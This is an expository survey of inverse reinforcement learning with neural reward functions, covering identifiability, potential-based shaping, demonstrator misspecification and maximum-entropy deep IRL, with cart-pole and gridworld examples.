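# Learning neural reward functions from demonstrations when the true reward is unknown

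## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers the goal of a person's or machine's behaviour from a record of that behaviour. It expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. IRL suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, gives two examples from earlier work, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

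Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have represented the reward as a neural network, which can take raw measurements as input. That flexibility makes errors harder to notice, and most applications have no correct reward to check the network against.

### States, actions and returns

The cart-pole problem, a standard exercise, illustrates the basic terms. A pole stands on a cart that moves along a frictionless track, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium, a library of test environments for reinforcement learning, documents one version in *Cart Pole*. In this version, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from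 the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Every step earns a reward of 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always push towards the side to which the pole leans" is a simple one. A trajectory is the sequence of states from one run, with or without the actions taken. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step:

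G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a run that lasts all 500 steps has a return of about 99.3, and a run in which the pole falls after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5. Since every step earns the same reward, the return depends only on how long the pole stayed up.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

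### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for the setting where the learner knows the agent's whole policy and for the more realistic one where it has only a finite set of trajectories. Trajectories recorded from an expert, human or machine, are called demonstrations, and nearly all later work starts from them. Formally, the learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward function and a set of demonstrations, and looks for the reward that best explains them. Ng and Russell already recognised that many rewards fit the same behaviour, so "best" has to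 be defined.

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations skips the reward altogether. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state, then uses the model as a policy. IRL takes more computation, and the usual justification is that the learned reward can be reused. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. For example, a policy copied from a cart-pole expert depends on how that particular pole responds to a push. If the pole's length is doubled, the policy pushes at the wrong moments, but a reward for keeping the pole up still applies.

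Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar argument about highway driving, where replaying an expert's trajectory fails because the traffic differs each time. They appealed to a presupposition of the field of reinforcement learning, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is plausible for the true reward, but a reward learned by IRL transfers only if it is also right about states that the demonstrations never reached.

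Some researchers want the reward for what it reveals about the demonstrator. Economists similarly estimate preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust describe an example from the Danish car market. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records held little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how they would respond to other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. A model that only predicted choices under the old tax could not have predicted these effects. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of also estimates preferences. It is a route model for Google Maps with 360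 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The level of instruction also caps the performance of a learner that copies a policy, as Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) observe in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*. A learner that optimises a reward function can do better than the demonstrator if the demonstrator was pursuing the same reward but falling short. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert tries to optimise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Syed and Schapire showed in 2007 that a learner may be able to outperform the human it learns from. However, a learner that chooses its reward to make the demonstrations look good will tend to end up near them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm chooses its reward this way, picking at each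 round the one under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.

### From hand-designed features to raw states

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by an engineer:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φ turns the state into a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. The engineer supplies the features, and the algorithm finds only the weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return of a policy is also a weighted sum, w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner's μ is within distance ε of the expert's, then the learner's expected return is within ε of the expert's for any weight vector of length at most 1, including the unknown true one. The learner can therefore perform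 about as well as the expert without finding the right weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily find them.

In their driving simulation, 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. From two minutes of careful driving, the algorithm learned a weight of −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right-hand lane. When the driver instead spent two minutes trying to hit as many cars as possible, the algorithm learned a weight of +0.234 on collisions. A person can read these weights and judge whether they make sense.

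When the reward is a weighted sum of features, most of the work is in designing the features. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter controller that learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 of them. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lists others, including the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow in table tennis. No choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. Suppose the features for cart-pole are just the four measured variables. Any weighted sum that depends on the angle rises as the pole leans one way and falls as it leans the other, so it cannot be highest when the pole is upright. To reward an upright pole, an engineer has to think of adding the square of the angle as a feature.

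A reward network removes that step by computing the reward directly from the measured state variables, through layers of adjustable units. The cart-pole network in *Learn to Exceed* (Tao and Cao, 2020) has four inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. Including biases, it has 193 adjustable numbers instead of four weights. A network like this can form a reward peak at the upright position without an engineer's help.

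Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a neural reward function on a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the three-by-three block centred on it were blue, negative if exactly five were blue, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can reproduce this, because turning one more cell blue must raise the reward when three are already blue and lower it when four are, whereas a fixed weight always changes the reward in the same direction. The network reconstructed the pattern accurately and outperformed both the linear method and two more flexible non-neural methods.

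In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the designed neighbourhood features with only the object in each cell. The network then needed more demonstrations, but as the number of demonstrations grew, its performance approached that of the version with designed features. Hilleli and El-Yaniv used even rawer input, the screen image of a racing game, with no access to the car's position or angle. Their network learned its reward from an instructor's labels of good and bad states, so this is not IRL, but it shows that a reward network can work from pixels.

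Fifteen hand-designed features confine the reward to combinations of things that an engineer considers relevant, whereas a network can attach reward to any regularity that separates the demonstrations from other behaviour, whether or not the demonstrator cared about it. Finn and colleagues raised this problem for learned costs (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed) and added two regularisation methods, which restrict the functions that training can produce. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw a mild case of the problem when they added irrelevant colours to another test map. Their network overfitted slightly more than a competing method based on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that favours smooth functions. A network is also much harder to inspect, because nobody can tell from 193 numbers what it rewards. One has to look at the rewards it gives out.

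### Hidden and absent true rewards

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can catch the errors. In a benchmark, the experimenter can, because they know the true reward and use it to score the result after hiding it from the learner. Wulfmeier and colleagues generated demonstrations from a policy that was optimal under the true reward, but made 30% of the actions random to imitate an imperfect expert. They trained the network on these demonstrations, optimised a policy for the learned reward, and computed that policy's regret, which is how much less true return it earned than the best policy.

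Arora and Doshi favour a closely related measure, the difference in true value between the expert's policy and the policy that the learned reward produces. They prefer it to comparing the learned and true rewards directly, because rewards that differ in scale and offset can have the same optimal policy. But computing the measure requires the true reward, and they accept that this limits its use to developing methods.

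In most applications, nobody has written down such a reward. Abbeel and Ng's paper includes one experiment with a known true reward and one without. In a gridworld of 128 by 128 cells, they drew the true reward at random, so they could show that their algorithm approached the expert's return with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. In a driving simulation, one of them drove as the expert. There was no true reward with which to score the learner, so they chose a policy by inspection, published videos, and compared how often the expert and the learner collided or used each lane. They remarked that the purpose of driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but is difficult to write as a function of the state.

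Recovering a reward that an experimenter has hidden is only moderate evidence that IRL will work when nobody knows the true reward. When an experimenter generates demonstrations by optimising the hidden reward, IRL's central assumption, that the demonstrator is optimising some reward, holds by construction. A human driver, however, may not be optimising any fixed function of the recorded variables.

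### Two requirements for a learned reward

Tao and Cao addressed the case of the absent reward directly. They use a state-only reward g(s), which depends on the current state and not on the action or the next state, so the demonstrations need not include actions. The return of a trajectory τ is then

G(τ) = g(s₁) + γg(s₂) + γ²g(s₃) + …

Tao and Cao set two requirements for a learned reward because they have no true reward for comparison. Policy learning on the learned reward must converge to a final policy with stable performance, and the learned reward must give good trajectories larger discounted returns than bad ones. Their algorithm, which learns the reward and the policy together, is one of several attempts to satisfy both requirements. The following sections examine how well learned rewards meet each one.

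A reward function can train a successful policy while containing almost no information about the task. In the cart-pole problem, a policy can learn to balance the pole from a reward of 1 in every state, because a run ends when the pole falls and longer runs therefore receive larger returns. All the information about the task is in the rule that ends the run. In the mountain-car problem, where an underpowered car has to reach a hilltop in as few steps as possible, the same constant reward gives the slowest runs the highest returns.

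Both requirements also depend on someone judging which trajectories are good without relying on the learned reward. For cart-pole, the length of the run is enough to judge by, and for a drone that has to land on a target, one can measure its distance from the target. For a style of driving, there may be only a person's opinion. Measuring stability doesn't remove the need for this judgement, because a policy that drops the pole on the tenth step of every run is perfectly stable.

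A reward network that separates good trajectories from bad ones may still be unsuitable for training a policy. Tests of this separation use trajectories already collected, whereas policy training searches for whatever states yield the most reward. It can reach states that appear in none of those trajectories, where no data have constrained the network's output.

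## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a reward

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. More data removes some of this ambiguity, but some would remain even if the learner knew the demonstrator's policy exactly. How much remains depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator. The ambiguity is greatest under the oldest assumption, that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

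### Rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator

A reward is feasible if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it. A reward of zero in every state is always feasible, because every policy then earns the same return. For this reason, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats finding one feasible reward as trivial and aims to recover the whole set. Any other constant reward is also feasible if all runs last equally long. If runs can end early, a positive constant becomes a bonus for each extra step, as in the cart-pole problem, and a negative constant becomes a penalty, as in the mountain-car problem.

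A reward can also fit the demonstrations by restating the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who has worked out the best action in each state can reward that action and give zero to all others. This reward contains only what behaviour cloning would have found.

Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward. This scales every return by the same factor, so the ranking of trajectories stays the same. The scale matters only if someone adds the learned reward to another one, such as a penalty for using fuel.

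Demonstrations reveal little about the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. If the demonstrator is optimal, the reward in unvisited states can take any value that doesn't make going there better than what the demonstrator did. For example, if a cart-pole expert never lets the pole lean more than 2 degrees, rewards of −1 and −1,000 at 8 degrees both fit the demonstrations. Even a high reward at 8 degrees fits if the rewards on the way there are low enough to cancel it.

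### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds a term to the reward for each move from a state s to a next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other change to the reward, apart from positive linear transformations, is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, but in IRL it can enter the learned reward unnoticed, because an optimal demonstrator behaves the same way with or without it.

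The effect on a trajectory's return follows from writing out the sum. For a trajectory with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same power of γ. These terms cancel, which leaves

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

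If a trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Shaping then lowers the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so their ranking does not change.

For short clips, however, potential-based shaping can reverse the ranking by return. For example, with γ = 1, two clips might start in the same state and have true returns of 3 and 1. The first ends in a state with potential 0 and the second in a state with potential 5. Apart from the shared constant −Φ(s₀), their shaped returns are 3 + 0 = 3 and 1 + 5 = 6, so the worse clip scores higher. Discounting weakens this effect as clips grow longer. With γ = 0.99 and the same true returns and potentials, the ranking reverses for clips of up to 91 steps but not for longer ones.

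*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) shows that every possible shaping preserves the order of infinite trajectories if and only if they have the same distribution of start states. Trajectories from different starts can change order because shaping shifts each return by the potential of its start state, Φ(s₀). Finite runs from a common start also keep their order if they all end in a terminal state, because the potential there must be zero to guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The order can change if a time limit cuts a run off before then. A learned reward that is a shaped copy of the true one can therefore train an optimal policy and still fail a test that ranks clips.

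### The right best trajectory with the wrong order below it

A reward that fits perfect demonstrations can still rank trajectories in the wrong order, even where reward shaping could not change that order. Muslimani and colleagues use an example with three driving trajectories. Driving safely to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and crashing has −50. Suppose a learned reward instead gives 10 to reaching the destination, 5 to crashing and 0 to staying parked, so that it ranks crashing above staying parked. A perfect driver reaches the destination in every run under either reward, so any number of perfect demonstrations would fit both.

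Under the true returns, a policy that either succeeds or crashes is worse than parking if it crashes in more than one run in six, but under the learned returns, even a policy that crashes every time is better than parking. A policy that cannot yet drive would therefore learn to crash before it learned to succeed if it were trained on the learned reward, and it might never learn to succeed if safe driving is hard to discover.

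### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

Mistakes carry information that perfect demonstrations lack. Under the maximum-entropy model, in an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(G(τ)/λ), where λ sets how noisy the demonstrator is. The difference between two returns then follows from how often the two trajectories occur:

G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = λ log[P(τ₁)/P(τ₂)]

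With λ = 10, the two rewards in the driving example predict clearly different behaviour:

| Trajectory | True return | Share of runs | Learned return | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 73.0% | 10 | 50.6% |
| Idle | 0 | 26.8% | 0 | 18.6% |
| Crash | −50 | 0.2% | 5 | 30.7% |

A few dozen runs would be enough to tell these apart. Measuring how bad a crash is takes far more runs, because only about 18 in 10,000 end in one. With λ = 1, a crash would occur about once for every 10²⁶ successes, so no real dataset would contain any. In theory, the model gives exact return differences, but a careful demonstrator provides almost no data on the worst outcomes. The frequencies also determine returns only relative to λ, so if λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is too.

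Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that maximum-entropy behaviour fixes the differences in return between all possible trajectories whenever the environment has no randomness and a single start state. They call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that behaviour fixes the reward of each action in each state, up to one constant added everywhere. They also showed that under the maximum-entropy model a constant reward explains only a demonstrator who acts at random, contrary to the common belief that it explains any behaviour.

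Randomness in the environment can prevent even weak identifiability. In one counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random next state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The demonstrator cannot steer towards that state, so their best policy is to act at random. A constant reward predicts the same behaviour, although it gives no extra reward to trajectories that visit the high-reward state.

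Kim, Shiragur and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans for a fixed number of steps. Shaping would then alter the demonstrator's behaviour, since the potential of the final state affects the return they are pursuing. For a demonstrator who plans without a deadline, Cao and colleagues proved that an ambiguity remains however much data there is. If π is the observed policy, then for any function v of the state the reward

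R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, and no other rewards do. The last two terms are shaping, with potential −v and an average over the possible next states. Setting v to zero gives λ log π(a|s), which again merely restates the policy. In a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 64 numbers. The policy supplies 48 independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other 16 are the free values of v.

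This ambiguity does not harm a policy trained in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward in this family gives the same difference in value between any two policies starting from the same state, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. The exact reward matters when either changes, when someone interprets the reward itself, or when someone scores clips that stop partway, because of the telescoping sum.

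### State-only rewards

Restricting the reward to the current state removes much of this freedom. A shaping term normally depends on the next state, so a state-only reward cannot contain it unless the potential is the same for all possible next states. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used this idea in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes. They call a learned reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered.

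Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment meets a decomposability condition. If the learner finds a state-only reward that produces the optimal policy in that environment, the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics. The optimal policy here is the maximum-entropy policy, which gives every action some probability. Their proof shows that the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant. Conversely, by Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

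The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails for a chessboard piece that must move one square up, down, left or right at each step. Every move changes the colour of the square it is on, so squares are linked only to others of the same colour. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones, shaping adds 0.9 to the reward on every white square and −1 on every black one. The shaped reward is still state-only and produces the same behaviour as the original. If the piece may also stay where it is, each square can lead to itself or to a square of the other colour. All squares are then linked, and the shaped reward is no longer state-only.

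Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the condition requires of the actions, and that on some readings it is insufficient. For example, all states can be linked in an environment with only one action, but watching the agent there reveals nothing about the reward. The counterexample with uniformly random moves shows the same problem, since its states are all linked and its true reward is state-only. In the version repaired by Cao and colleagues, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked, provided that the environment has no randomness or that each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

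Even that constant matters when runs can end early, as in the mountain-car problem. The learner then has to determine it in some other way, for example by setting the reward to zero after a run ends and including the state that follows in the training data.

However, a state-only reward cannot penalize an action itself, such as braking hard or burning fuel, unless the recorded state shows its effect. It also cannot distinguish entering a junction on green from entering it on red if the state records only the car's position. An engineer can add the missing information to the state, such as the previous action or the colour of the light. But Skalse and colleagues note that the demonstrations may lack this information, and restricting the reward to states then amounts to assuming that it does not matter. Cao and colleagues derived a check based on the fact that a state-only reward can explain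 an observed policy only if a certain system of equations has a solution. The system has more equations than unknowns, so many policies fail the check, but passing it does not prove that the demonstrator's reward was state-only.

### Several environments and several demonstrators

Demonstrations of the same reward under different conditions reveal more about it. Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two maximum-entropy demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. Each policy gives a set of equations for the reward, and under this condition any two rewards that satisfy both sets differ only by a constant. In practice the policies are estimates, and if the environments are too similar, small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward.

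A deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues extended results by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues on demonstrators who plan for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the reward does not change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth. If moves have no randomness, the agent can stay in its start state, and every other state can be reached from there in at most d moves, then a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

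Applying a learned reward in a new environment can expose an ambiguity that had no effect in the old one. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching A and −10 for reaching B has the same expected value as a reward of 0 for both, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. In an environment where the same action leads to A 90% of the time, the first reward averages 8 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the transition probabilities change, the expected learned reward in the new environment can take any value. Rewards that do not depend on the next state avoid this problem, which is a further argument for the state-only restriction.

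The results so far require a demonstrator who is optimal or noisy in a known way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a known limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The learner rules out every reward under which any demonstrator would fall short by more than ε, and keeps the rest.

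Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set is sure to shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough ε and spends enough time on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, an ε below 0.2/100 = 0.002 is small enough, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. Even when no demonstrator is near-optimal, the set can come close to the one that an optimal demonstrator would have given. This requires that the demonstrators together expose every badly wrong reward and that their ε limits are nearly exact.

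Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also constructed datasets on which the error of maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods stays fixed while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. These special cases show that the older methods can fail in this way, but not how often they do. The new method still leaves some ambiguity, because a constant reward satisfies every demonstrator's limit and the learner needs another rule to avoid choosing it.

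### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

People are neither optimal nor noisy in exactly the way the maximum-entropy model assumes. A learner that uses this model cannot detect the mismatch by checking how well the model fits. For any policy that gives every action some probability, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly under the model. The learner therefore infers that a driver who brakes late out of inattention likes braking late.

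Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, asked whether a learner could infer the demonstrator's irrationality and reward together. They described a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Many such pairs produce the same policy. The person may be fully rational and want to do exactly what they did, be fully anti-rational and want the opposite, or follow a fixed habit unrelated to any reward. Choosing the simplest pair does not rule out these degenerate explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that they are about as simple as any pair that fits. They argued that the pair we would consider correct is probably more complex, and that the learner therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

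Their result rules out learning a reward with no assumptions about the planner. Practical IRL makes such assumptions, so the question is how wrong they can be before the learned reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate studied this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one common model, Boltzmann rationality, an action's probability increases exponentially with its expected return, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. A learner using this model still finds a reward with the right optimal policy if the demonstrator's most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, whatever the pattern of mistakes. This guarantee does not hold for a learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal.

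Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.5 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to them. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that the later reward is at most 1.01. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

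One approach is to learn the demonstrator's biases instead of assuming them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural planner to imitate how a demonstrator plans. One version used some tasks with known rewards, and another assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the bias could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one, but the neural planner was only approximate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This result applies to the planners of 2019, and a more accurate planner would shift the comparison in favor of learning the bias.

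Another reply, from Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, is to limit how much return each demonstrator's mistakes can lose in total, without assuming what kind of mistakes they are. If the limit is small enough, the learner can reject the anti-rational explanation, because someone who pursued the opposite of their reward would fall far short of the best return. The limit has to come from outside the demonstrations, for instance from knowledge of how skilled a driver is. If it is too strict, the method can discard the true reward.

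## Fitting a reward network by maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy model assigns a probability to every trajectory under a given reward, so a learner can adjust the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) represented the reward as a weighted sum of features, which later researchers replaced with a neural network.

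### The model and its gradient

With the noise level λ set to 1 and no discounting, the model is

P(τ) = exp(G(τ))/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(G) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziebart and colleagues arrived at this form by starting from Abbeel and Ng's condition that the learner's average feature totals match the expert's. Many distributions over trajectories meet that condition. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the match requires.

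Under this model, trajectories with equal returns are equally likely. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that instead assigns probabilities to the roads at each junction, according to the best return available afterwards, gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each.

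Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose road network has over 300,000 segments. On held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The junction-by-junction model reached 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, which both models do, and the maximum-entropy model added only 1.5 percentage points.

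To fit the reward, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the N demonstrations:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ G(τᵢ) − log Z

Raising the reward of a state s by a small amount raises the return of each trajectory by that amount times its number of visits to s. The first term therefore grows at a rate equal to the average number of visits in the demonstrations, μ_D(s). The second term, log Z, grows at a rate equal to the average number of visits that the model predicts, E[μ(s)]. The gradient is the difference:

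∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]

The reward rises in states that the demonstrator visits more often than the model predicts and falls in states that the demonstrator visits less often. For a reward network with weights θ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]] ∂r(s)/∂θ

Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, computes the last factor. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the environment has no randomness, L has no local peaks where training could get stuck. L may have such peaks when the reward is a network, so two training runs on the same demonstrations can end with different rewards.

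### An example with an unvisited state

Suppose that every run starts in S and ends after one move in X, Y or Z. Of ten demonstrations, eight end in X, two in Y and none in Z. If all rewards start at zero, the model predicts each ending one third of the time:

| State | Demonstrated visits per run | Expected visits per run | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 0.8 | 0.333 | +0.467 |
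| Y | 0.2 | 0.333 | −0.133 |
| Z | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 |

Training raises r(X) and lowers r(Y) and r(Z) until the predicted shares of X and Y reach 80% and 20%. At that point, r(X) − r(Y) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Training cannot determine r(S), because every run visits S exactly once, so r(S) changes all returns equally. The gradient for Z equals minus its predicted share, which is never zero, so r(Z) falls without limit.

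A regulariser stops the fall. One simple choice subtracts (c/2) times the sum of the squared rewards from L, where c sets the strength of the penalty. The same ten demonstrations then give these rewards:

| c | r(X) | r(Y) | r(Z) | Predicted share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 9.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 0.9 | −3.2 | 0.3% |

Between the last two rows, the gap between X and Y hardly changes, but r(Z) drops by 1.2. The demonstrations show only that Z is worse than X and Y, and the engineer's choice of c determines how much worse.

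The architecture can have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose the only input is a position, with X at 1, Y at 0 and Z at −1, and the reward is one weight times the position. The best fit is a weight of 1.72, which gives Z a reward of −1.72. The demonstrations contain no visits to Z, but because the reward is linear in position, Z's reward must be the negative of X's.

In a larger problem, some states appear neither in the demonstrations nor in the runs that the model predicts, so the gradient with respect to their rewards is practically zero. The rewards that the network outputs for these states depend on its initial weights and on what it learned about states with similar inputs.

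### Maximum entropy deep IRL

The method that Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximum entropy deep IRL, repeats five steps:

1. The network computes a reward for every state, which produces a reward map.
2. Value iteration finds the maximum-entropy policy for this map. It repeatedly updates Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) until the values settle. The policy is then π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
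3. Starting with probability 1 in the start state, the algorithm spreads this probability forward, one step at a time, according to the policy and the environment's transition probabilities. Adding up the probabilities over all steps gives the expected visits to each state.
4. The algorithm subtracts the expected visits from the demonstrated visits.
5. Backpropagation turns these differences into a gradient for every weight, and the optimiser updates the network. A further term, weight decay, pulls the weights towards zero.

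Steps 2 and 3 avoid listing the trajectories. With 4 actions and 20 steps there are about a trillion action sequences, but value iteration goes through the states only once per update.

When transitions are random, step 2 averages V over the possible next states, as in a later variant called maximum causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues' original algorithm averages exp(V) instead. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, the gamble is worth about 9.3 under the original algorithm and 5 under the later one. Under the original model, demonstrators would therefore take gambles that a person maximising average return would refuse. Rawat and Rust note that the causal variant is nearly equivalent to economists' models of dynamic discrete choice under their usual assumptions.

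Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms for the original maximum entropy method compute the expected visits only approximately when transitions are random. In their experiments, computing the visits exactly gave better reward functions.

### Results on grids and on real movement

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of grid. One is the red and blue grid described earlier. The other, Objectworld, is a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, a negative reward if it lies only within three cells of the first, and zero reward otherwise. The remaining colours are distractors that don't affect the reward.

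As before, 30% of the demonstrator's actions were random. The score was regret under the hidden true reward, which Wulfmeier and colleagues call the expected value difference. They also computed this score on new random maps to check whether the network had memorised the training map.

The linear method could not represent Objectworld's rule. The network matched the Gaussian-process method once it had enough demonstrations, but the Gaussian-process method needed fewer. On the red and blue grid, the network needed fewer. A block of nine cells has 512 possible colourings, and the Gaussian-process method gave inaccurate rewards to colourings it had not seen, because it assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards. A method thus needs less data when its built-in assumptions suit the true reward.

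In these tests the network processed each cell separately, using features that already described its surroundings. For the raw-input experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues used five layers, with filters three cells wide in the first two, so that the network could combine the contents of neighbouring cells itself. This network could at best match the version with designed features, because the experimenters had defined the true reward using those features.

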